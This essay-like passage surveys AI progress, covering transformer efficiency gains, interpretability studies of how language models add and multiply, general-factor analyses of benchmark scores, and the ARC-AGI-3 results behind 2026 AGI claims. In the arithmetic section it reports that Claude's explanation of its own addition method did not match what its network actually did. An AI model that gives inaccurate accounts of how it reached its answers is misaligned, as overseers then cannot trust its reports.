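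The researchers trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The advantage was about 8-fold at the lower of two performance standards and 29-fold at the higher one. By extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023, they could account for a total saving of 3,360-fold. Since savings multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is by how many times each improvement doubled efficiency.

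| Improvement | Saving | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | about 2.6-fold | 12% |

Two improvements therefore account for 88 percent of the doublings, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But they save this much computation only for developers with huge computing budgets, which supports Hanson's emphasis on hardware. The result is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million learned numbers, and because the second row assumes that developers followed the published advice of the time. The total excludes better selection of training text because Gundlach and colleagues considered the available estimates too uncertain.

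It also leaves out the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. This later training has become much more important since 2023. Outsiders cannot make a similar breakdown of the leading companies' late-2026 models, because the companies publish few details. Some Chinese developers publish more. DeepSeek, for example, has described many separate changes to the network, the precision of its arithmetic and the stages of training.

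### A short program and a large network

The programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a program of about 1,000 lines that can train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, without any ready-made AI software. At 40 characters a line, the program takes up about 40 kilobytes. The networks that such programs produce are much larger:

| Item | What it contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Simple training program | 1,000 lines of code | 40 kilobytes |
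| Smallest version of GPT-2 | 124 million numbers of 4 bytes | 500 megabytes |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion numbers of 2 bytes | 350 gigabytes |
| A network with a trillion numbers | A trillion numbers of 2 bytes | 2 terabytes |

Training the larger networks takes more code, much of it to divide the work among thousands of chips. But even if the program had 10,000 lines, the trillion-number network would be five million times as large. The network learns French and chemistry from its training text, not from the program.

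A large network may still have a short description. Anyone who has the program and the training data can produce the network again, so, if K is the length of the shortest description,

K(network) ≤ K(program) + K(training data),

apart from a small correction. For AlphaZero, the data add almost nothing, because the program generates its own games from the rules. A few thousand lines of code therefore specify all of the tens of millions of numbers in its network, though working them out takes a great deal of computing. GPT-3, by contrast, learned from about 300 billion pieces of text, which take up more than a terabyte. No known short program could generate that text, because it records what people have discovered, invented and said.

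### What each side can claim

Yudkowsky can point out that one fairly simple design now works in a very wide range of fields, and that nobody had to enter the knowledge by hand. Hanson can reply that the design is useless without enormous amounts of human content and computing power, and that large companies with many contributors built the leading systems. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. Language models have come much closer to this than he expected, but their data are hardly raw, since people had already put the knowledge into words.

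Of the four claims, the short-description claim gains the most support. Even a 10,000-line program is less than a hundredth the size of the functional part of the human genome, which is about 50 megabytes. But the learner that the program describes needs far more teaching than a child does. Reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 5,000 years at eight hours a day. Byrnes thinks that language models lack the simple core of intelligence. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that these models already have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and that researchers still needed many years to find it. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 2008, when he told Hanson that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from how soon anyone will find them.

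These systems support the unity claim only indirectly, since that claim is about people. They show that one learning method can produce skills in many fields, as Cannell thinks it does in the cortex, but a network trained by one method might still contain many specialised parts. They provide no evidence about the small-difference claim, since nobody built them by modifying something like an ape.

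They also do not establish the necessity claim. Cyc's failure shows only that one attempt to enter knowledge by hand did not work, and Cyc was more a collection of facts than a set of specialized systems. The record does fit MIRI's weaker forecast that engineers would find a general learner first because it is easier to find. Developers got broad ability from one learning method before anyone got it by combining specialized systems.

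## How language models do arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic through training to predict text, which happens to include sums, prices, dates and tables. Nobody programs arithmetic into them, so whatever method a model uses to calculate that 226 − 68 is 158 comes from general learning. Researchers can examine a model's parts far more closely than a brain's, which lets them see what kind of arithmetic this learning produces.

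### Altering a calculation to find its parts

In activation patching, the main technique, researchers run the network on “21 + 17 =” and save each part's output. Then they run it on “226 − 68 =”, replacing one part's output with the one saved from the first run. If the network still gives 158, that part probably matters little for this problem. If the probability shifts from 158 towards 38, the part carries information that the answer depends on. Researchers repeat this for every part and many problems to find the circuit, the smallest set of parts that does the calculation.

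Researchers can also disable part of a network by setting its output to zero or to its average value. This is like studying patients with brain injuries, except that researchers can remove a single artificial neuron, put it back and test the same network again.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both techniques on four freely available models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They describe the smaller Llama, which has 8 billion learned numbers, in the most detail. It treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one piece of text, so it can produce an entire answer at once.

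In this model, a few parts copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the place where the answer will appear. Neurons in the second half of the network's 32 layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent, can do most of this computation. Each responds to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to features of a single number, such as whether the first one is even.

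Several neurons together determine the answer. In a simplified example, one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and a third favours answers from 120 to 160, so only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one such rule of thumb.

Knocking out all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The loss was partial because other rules also support each answer. In Pythia, knocking out 25 neurons per layer, chosen from those for the different rules that applied to a problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

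When the model got a problem wrong, the rule neurons that applied gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got a problem right, even though more of them applied. The researchers had expected that the model might fail when too few rules applied. A weakness of the study is that people chose the categories of rule, and the network may divide the rules differently.

### Adding on a clock face

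Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found what looks more like a proper method. They tested three models on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1-8B got 98 percent.

These networks represent a number partly by its position on several circles. One circle has ten positions, so 7, 17 and 27 all fall at the same point. Others have 2, 5 and 100 positions. The networks also represent the number by a value that rises as the number gets larger. Combining this value with the ten-position circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which numbers ten apart are directly above one another.

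To add on a clock face, one starts at the first number and turns the hand by the second. This is how 7 + 6 works:

| Positions on the clock | Angle for 7 | Turn for 6 | Final angle | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | 216° | It is 3 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | 468°, or 108° | It ends in 3 |
| 100 | 25.2° | 21.6° | 46.8° | It is 13 |

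The hundred-hour clock would be enough if the network could read it exactly. But its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 13 into 12 or 14. Positions on the ten-hour clock are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much harder to get wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the networks use clocks because adding along the rising line alone would be less accurate.

They tested the idea by patching, which meant replacing the network's real values for a number with values calculated from a nine-term helix. These worked almost as well in addition. They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The helix worked less well in some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the networks probably represent numbers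 in other ways too.

One study found an algorithm where the other found only rules of thumb, even though two of the models were the same. Both studies may be describing the same thing at different levels. A neuron that responds when the ten-hour clock points near 8 would look like a neuron with the rule "the answer ends in 8". When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the important neurons' inputs in GPT-J with predictions from the clocks, the model kept about 75 percent of its performance.

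Some disagreement remains. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular patterns as only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one method among several. The rotation itself could use a standard formula,

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

but they could not find where the network carries it out. Many neurons that each handle a few cases might add up to something that only resembles a rotation.

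### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's study of one of its own commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated tasks, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers built a substitute network out of 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They traced how the features influence one another, then checked the results by altering the original model.

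"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that run at the same time when a model adds 36 and 59. One uses rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. The answer is 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, but they found no sign of this method in the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the calculations without such guidance. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

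The feature for 6 + 9 is also active outside explicit addition problems. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps predict that an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. It also helps predict the publication year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

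A specialised part can thus be useful in very different settings. The model carried its addition across settings better than the Indian children whose market arithmetic transferred poorly to school problems. It is still unclear how the network detects that a citation calls for addition. The researchers' method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. All the models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may calculate differently.

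### Why networks struggled with long multiplication

Addition is relatively easy for a network because each digit of the answer depends mostly on the digits in one column. In multiplication, digits far apart have to be combined. For 37 × 24, the steps from right to left are:

- Ones: 7 × 4 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2.
- Tens: 3 × 4 + 7 × 2 + 2 = 28, so write 8 and carry 2.
- Hundreds: 3 × 2 + 2 = 8, so write 8.

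With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products directly and on six more through the carry.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on about 80,000 such problems, using only the final answers. The networks got fewer than 1 percent of the answers entirely right, whether they had two layers or twelve. They soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never mastered the four in between. Small adjustments no longer helped, because the networks had not formed the links between distant digits needed to compute those four.

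The same two-layer design succeeded with different training. In one version, the training examples at first included every intermediate step, and the researchers removed a few more symbols from these steps in each round until only the problem and answer remained. The network then got every test problem right. Its first layer stored products of pairs of digits, and its second layer retrieved the ones it needed. In another version, the network never saw written steps but was also trained to predict the running total for each digit, such as the 28 in the tens column above. It reached 99 percent accuracy.

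Ordinary training therefore failed to find a solution that the network could represent. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion learned numbers that reached 95 percent, so the limit was not universal. Their remedy also requires knowing in advance which intermediate quantity matters.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication does not inherently require links between distant digits. Wei attributes the apparent need for them to writing both numbers in a single row and expecting an answer in a fixed number of steps. He instead arranged binary numbers in a grid, where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. A very small network then repeatedly applied the same rule to each cell and its neighbours, moving the products diagonally into one column and passing carries along it.

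This network has only 321 learned parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of up to six binary digits, and it made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Transformers learned single steps on the same grid perfectly, but failed on larger grids when they had to repeat the steps many times.

The result is impressive, but Wei gave the network a great deal of help. The grid already contained all the products, and training showed the network the correct next state at every step, so it only had to learn to move numbers and carry. It can do nothing else. The two studies are also more compatible than Wei suggests. Bai and colleagues explain why a transformer has trouble with a row of digits, and Wei shows that many small steps and a different layout avoid the trouble, much as setting out a multiplication in columns helps schoolchildren.

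### Written steps and code

A language model runs through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. If it must answer a long multiplication immediately, it has to do the whole calculation in very few passes through those layers. If it can write down intermediate results, it can read them back and use the layers again for each step, much as people write partial products on paper.

Written reasoning makes a large difference to current models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without it, most models get over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but even the leading models cannot do five-digit ones. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test whose largest problems use two nine-digit numbers. Models of this generation usually reason in writing before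 they answer, which would explain how they got past the five-digit limit.

The test's author calls this a major improvement on May 2025, when no model solved the nine-digit problem. But the older models' zero on that problem means very little, because the answer key was wrong. The checking program had rounded the correct product, 121,932,631,112,635,269, so it would have marked the right answer as wrong.

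Written steps help only if each one is small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained very small models to divide by guessing large multiples, and they got about 4 percent right. With digit-by-digit long division and lessons in order of difficulty, they got 87 percent right. They still did badly at multiplication, because the written method required them to add as many as nine numbers in one step. The models also did not learn a method that worked for numbers of any length, since they got every problem with unfamiliar four-digit numbers wrong.

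Larger models also make more mistakes as a calculation gets longer, even with written reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute this to small errors in how the network directs its attention, which build up until one of them changes a digit. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, *c*, a noise rate, *r*, and the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such ways, the formula becomes

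accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98 percent at length 50 to 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. If every step had the same independent chance of failing, accuracy would fall from 98 percent at length 50 to only about 93 percent at length 200. People's mental multiplication also gets worse faster than the number of steps would predict, though the cause may be different.

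Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1, and it fitted most tasks well. Accuracy fell in the same way when the prompt spelled out the method, so the errors were probably slips in carrying out a method rather than failures to find one. Labelling each digit with its place value reduced the errors in multiplication. The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. Once the prompt made the model follow one method, the formula fitted.

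Language models can avoid arithmetic errors by running code. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could run code and usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

Running code helps strong models less in everyday scientific work. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that it raised accuracy only modestly, though it made long calculations more reliable and prevented errors such as lost minus signs. Written-out reasoning has mattered more for overall progress. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in ability since GPT-4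 to it, rather than to models doing more in a single pass.

### Specialised circuits from one way of learning

One training method produced all these clocks, tables and rules of thumb in networks that started with no parts for arithmetic. The resulting parts are quite specialised. In the smaller Llama 3, about 45 percent of the neurons most important for one operation are not among the most important for any other. Damage to certain neurons could therefore impair subtraction much more than addition, as happened in some of the patients Dowker describes. A neurologist who knew nothing about the network's training might well conclude that it had a built-in subtraction module.

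The networks are an example of how one way of learning can produce uneven, makeshift skills, as the unity claim allows. They are not evidence that people learn this way. They also do not support the stronger claim that a general mind must use one undivided process for all its thinking, since Claude used two processes even to add 36 and 59.

Language models' arithmetic only partly resembles human arithmetic. Both people and models memorise one-digit sums, and both can estimate a result separately from working it out. But people inherit a rough sense of quantity, while models have to learn theirs. People also do most mental calculations one step at a time, whereas a model can run several computations at once.

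The multiplication studies are hard to reconcile with Jacob Cannell's view that a universal learner with enough size and training will acquire any such skill. Bai's two-layer network was large enough to represent a complete solution, but it didn't find one when trained on 80,000 correct answers. It succeeded when the training included intermediate steps or running totals. Children don't usually discover long multiplication from a list of answers either. If people do share one general way of learning, much of its power may come from how well it uses teaching.

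## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

A language model does arithmetic using many specialised parts, yet a model that is good at arithmetic is usually good at law, history and programming too. Psychologists found more than a century ago that people's abilities also tend to rise together. They have argued ever since about whether a single general ability is the cause, and AI researchers are now having a similar argument about language models.

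### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Marks in French and English, for example, had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. He proposed that every test measures both a general ability, which he called *g*, and something specific to that test.

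If *g* is all that two tests have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with *g*. Two such tests that correlate with *g* at 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Spearman thought that real scores fitted this pattern well.

Researchers now often use principal component analysis. They first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance, a measure of spread, of 1. They then find the weighted total of the test scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This total is the first component. Its variance divided by the number of tests is the share of all the variation that it explains.

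Suppose that five tests all correlate with one another at 0.875. Each then gets the same weight, 1/√5. The plain sum of the five scores has a variance of 22.5, which is 5 for the tests themselves plus 20 × 0.875 for the ten pairs, each counted twice. The weights divide this by five, so the first component has a variance of

1 + 4 × 0.875 = 4.5.

That is 90 percent of the total variance of 5. If the five tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still explain 20 percent.

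Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that the tests share from the variation specific to each test. It would give 87.5 percent for the same scores. Some researchers instead report a factor's share of only the shared variation. Percentages from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that such correlations can arise without any general ability. Imagine that a mind has 100 small abilities, which vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. One test uses 81 and another uses 64. On average they have about 52 in common, which gives a correlation of

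52 / √(81 × 64) = 52/72 ≈ 0.72.

This is the same correlation as in the example with *g*. Thomson's account also reproduces the product rule, since 0.9 and 0.8 are the square roots of 0.81 and 0.64. If five tests each used seven-eighths of the small abilities, they would correlate at about 0.875, and the first component would again explain about 90 percent of the variance.

The correlations alone therefore cannot show whether Spearman or Thomson was right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes them. Psychologists have found psychometric *g* in many populations, but psychological *g*, which the unity claim depends on, remains a hypothesis.

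Some mechanisms that researchers have found inside language models look like Thomson's small abilities. For example, the part of Claude that adds a 6 and a 9 also helps it predict the publication year of a journal article. But on Thomson's account, test scores correlate strongly only if most small abilities are useful in most tests. A mind like this would have no single core, but different tasks would still use many of the same abilities.

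### One factor or several

To apply these methods to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks, as a test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They then compared the models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge.

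All the correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent for people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

The models' factor may look stronger partly because of the tests. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Many were also far longer than any test a person could sit through, which reduces the effect of luck on scores. When the researchers used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still slightly above the 0.55 to 0.60 typical of the verbal parts of a human intelligence test.

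In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) similarly found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks.

Ten models also took some tests that psychologists use on people. One of these was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. Models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result suggests that a general factor can look broader than it is because the usual benchmarks resemble one another. People did much better with pictures than with a version made of letters and symbols, while models tended to do better with text.

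Some analyses have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) cites another analysis that found eight, and points out that the number depends on the rule researchers use to decide when to stop adding factors.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

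Krakauer wanted to know whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 22 models had results on all four benchmarks he used to compare periods. These covered exam questions, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics and programming.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Explained by first component |
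|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In his account, the factor was strongest when every laboratory used the same method of building bigger networks and training them on more text. It weakened as laboratories began to specialise, particularly after reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

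The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer checked his results by shuffling the scores on each benchmark, so that any remaining correlation was due to chance. With seven models, one shuffle in 20 produced a first component of about 64 percent or more. With four models, chance would produce such a high figure more often, so the last row of the table provides almost no evidence either way. He acknowledges that four models are too few for the test and that he cannot confirm a second factor in any period.

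The decline could also be due to leading models getting close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When scores are nearly the same, small chance differences determine the ranking and correlations fall, even if the models' abilities are as closely related as before.

Larger samples still show a general factor. Zhu used a leaderboard from July 2026, when reasoning models had been common for well over a year. Across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (some were the same model with different settings), the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79 percent of the variation.

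### Handing work to tools

Krakauer also argues that the meaning of the general factor has changed, because models now use tools such as code interpreters and search engines for part of their reasoning. If a tool does the step-by-step work, the difference between models is how well they generalise across fields of knowledge.

His main evidence comes from a set of five benchmarks, which adds difficult science questions to the other four. When he added DeepSeek V3 to the analysis, the weights of the first component shifted more than they had for any earlier model. In a separate analysis of six benchmarks, programming contributed much less to the first component than knowledge and mathematics did.

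This evidence is thin. The shift is 6.4 degrees and depends heavily on one model, since removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample moves the weights back by almost as much. The second analysis included only nine models. The data also don't show which models used tools, and Krakauer says the benchmarks were designed for models working without tools. He compares this to testing a literate person's intelligence while forbidding her to write. This limitation may be a good reason to change the tests, but it makes the scores poor evidence about the effects of tools.

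After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative and that the average is −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation, with models gaining in one ability at the expense of another, but the arithmetic would produce negative correlations anyway. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. What is left for each model must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the five weights were exactly equal and each benchmark had the same variation left over, the average correlation would have to be −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found.

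Some pairs of abilities correlate more strongly than others, which suggests that there are narrower abilities beneath the general factor. Competition mathematics correlates with difficult science, and school arithmetic with programming.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which would produce correlations between abilities even if each had improved for separate reasons. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of all ages because both increase with age. Krakauer and Zhu therefore repeated their analyses after subtracting the score expected for each model's release date.

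Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did something similar for model size, measured by how many learned numbers a network contains. He used 4,395 models and 19 sets of difficult questions, which included detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects.

| Analysis | What it adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
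| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general factor shrinks in each case but does not disappear. Zhu's estimate is very uncertain, since the true change could be anywhere from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Even after adjustment for size, the average correlation in Kearns's data is about as high as it is among people.

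Kearns argues that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a stand-in for the size of the AI system. When he analysed his own set of scores in the usual way, one factor explained 72 percent of the variation they shared. He then built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. This model produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41, 36 and 14 percent.

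But the split did not depend on information about size, because he got nearly the same three factors, at 41, 37 and 14 percent, with the S-shaped curve alone. Researchers may therefore find one large factor or several depending on how they convert test scores into abilities.

An effect of size doesn't necessarily count against general ability either. If a bigger network is better at everything because it can store and combine more information, then size is the kind of common cause Spearman was looking for. This would resemble Cantlon and Piantadosi's proposal that humans are more capable than other primates because they have greater information capacity. Adjusting for release dates calls for the same caution because, as Zhu points out, it also removes real progress.

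Models also learn from much the same text. A model trained on more of the web, or on a better selection of it, will learn more law and more medicine, even if neither subject helps it learn the other. Krakauer adds that laboratories know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models and train with those in mind. A laboratory with a large budget can prepare its models for all of them, so their scores would rise together even if each kind of preparation helped with only one benchmark.

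Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that researchers have to rule out other explanations to show that an ability causes test scores. He thinks only a handful of benchmarks define what they measure as clearly as good psychological tests do. Kearns likewise says his data cannot establish causes, and suggests altering the circuits inside a model that seem to produce an ability. If damaging one set of parts made a model worse at law, programming and arithmetic alike, that would be much better evidence of a shared capacity than any correlation.

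A single score also leaves out some information about a model's abilities. Zhu tried to predict how models would do on benchmarks of paid work and tool use from their other results. A simple average accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. This small gain disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall.

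### Why differences within a group cannot explain a gap between groups

Even a perfectly measured *g* would not show what separates humans from chimpanzees, because *g* is derived from differences among humans. Among used cars, those that brake well also tend to start and steer well, mostly because some owners look after their cars better. A factor analysis of these cars would find a general factor that mostly reflects maintenance. It would not show that cars are faster than horse-drawn carts because they have engines, since every car in the sample has one.

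An ability that all healthy people have to the same degree cannot contribute to correlations among people's abilities, however important it is. The sources of variation among people, such as health, schooling and many small genetic differences, may have little to do with the gap in ability between species.

Testing people and chimpanzees together would not solve the problem. Two tests could be uncorrelated within each species while people score four standard deviations higher than chimpanzees on both. In a sample with equal numbers of each species, that difference would add 4 to each test's variance of 1 and 4 to their covariance, so the tests would correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. With five such tests, the first component would explain 84 percent of the variation, but it would reflect only the fact that people did better on all of them. Yudkowsky starts from that fact and tries to explain it. Putting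 old and new language models into one sample creates the same problem.

Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers that learned by predicting text. The correlations reflect only differences between models, so they cannot reveal what this shared design contributes to all of them. A strong general factor could come from differences in size, data or money, so it would not show that the models have a simple core. A weak one could appear even if the models have a simple core, because laboratories could train the same simple learner for different jobs and get models with different strengths.

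## What "general" means in artificial general intelligence

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on reaching AGI, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Brockman replied that the AGI era was beginning, whether one dated it to “this model, the last one, or the next one”, according to ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026). Neither man gave a definition or a test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

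OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. There is little evidence that Astra meets this definition. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of paid work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra ranked well below OpenAI's previous model on an independent version of that test, which covers 44 occupations. The result that attracted the most attention came from a set of games.

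### A test of unfamiliar games

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* proposes to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Roughly, his formula credits a system for how much the new tasks differ from what it has met before, then divides by the knowledge it started with and the practice it needed. Suppose two systems play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. A test of skill would score them equally, but by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. He does not use skill itself as the measure because designers can reach almost any level of it with enough practice data.

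The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard for each level:

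score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent. People solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

Six months later, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with another, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. In the standard setup, a model carries over only the notes it decides to write. The other setup also keeps its earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Other models show similar gaps:

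| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures for GPT-6.2, released in November, and ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard setup with 81.2 percent. ARC Prize also lists 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon but doesn't name the setup.

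Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the more generous setup even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard setup. But the title goes too far, because the extra software contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its own thoughts, as any human player does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use but rejects software that contains knowledge about the benchmark. That distinction is sensible, as Claude Opus 4.6's results show. It scored 97.1 percent with software written for one game, and zero with the same setup on an unfamiliar game.

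Even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, repeated this when he announced Astra's results, and the foundation notes that its games are closed and predictable, unlike the world. The score also covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts only actions within the game. A model loses no points for long reasoning between moves or for practice during training.

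That practice may have mattered. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on that benchmark in July 2026, but improved much less on a private collection of puzzle games called Witness. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than an older Claude model. One would expect this if part of the improvement was skill at a particular kind of game. The foundation plans another benchmark for early 2027 to test the ability to invent new ideas.

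### Rewards in every possible environment

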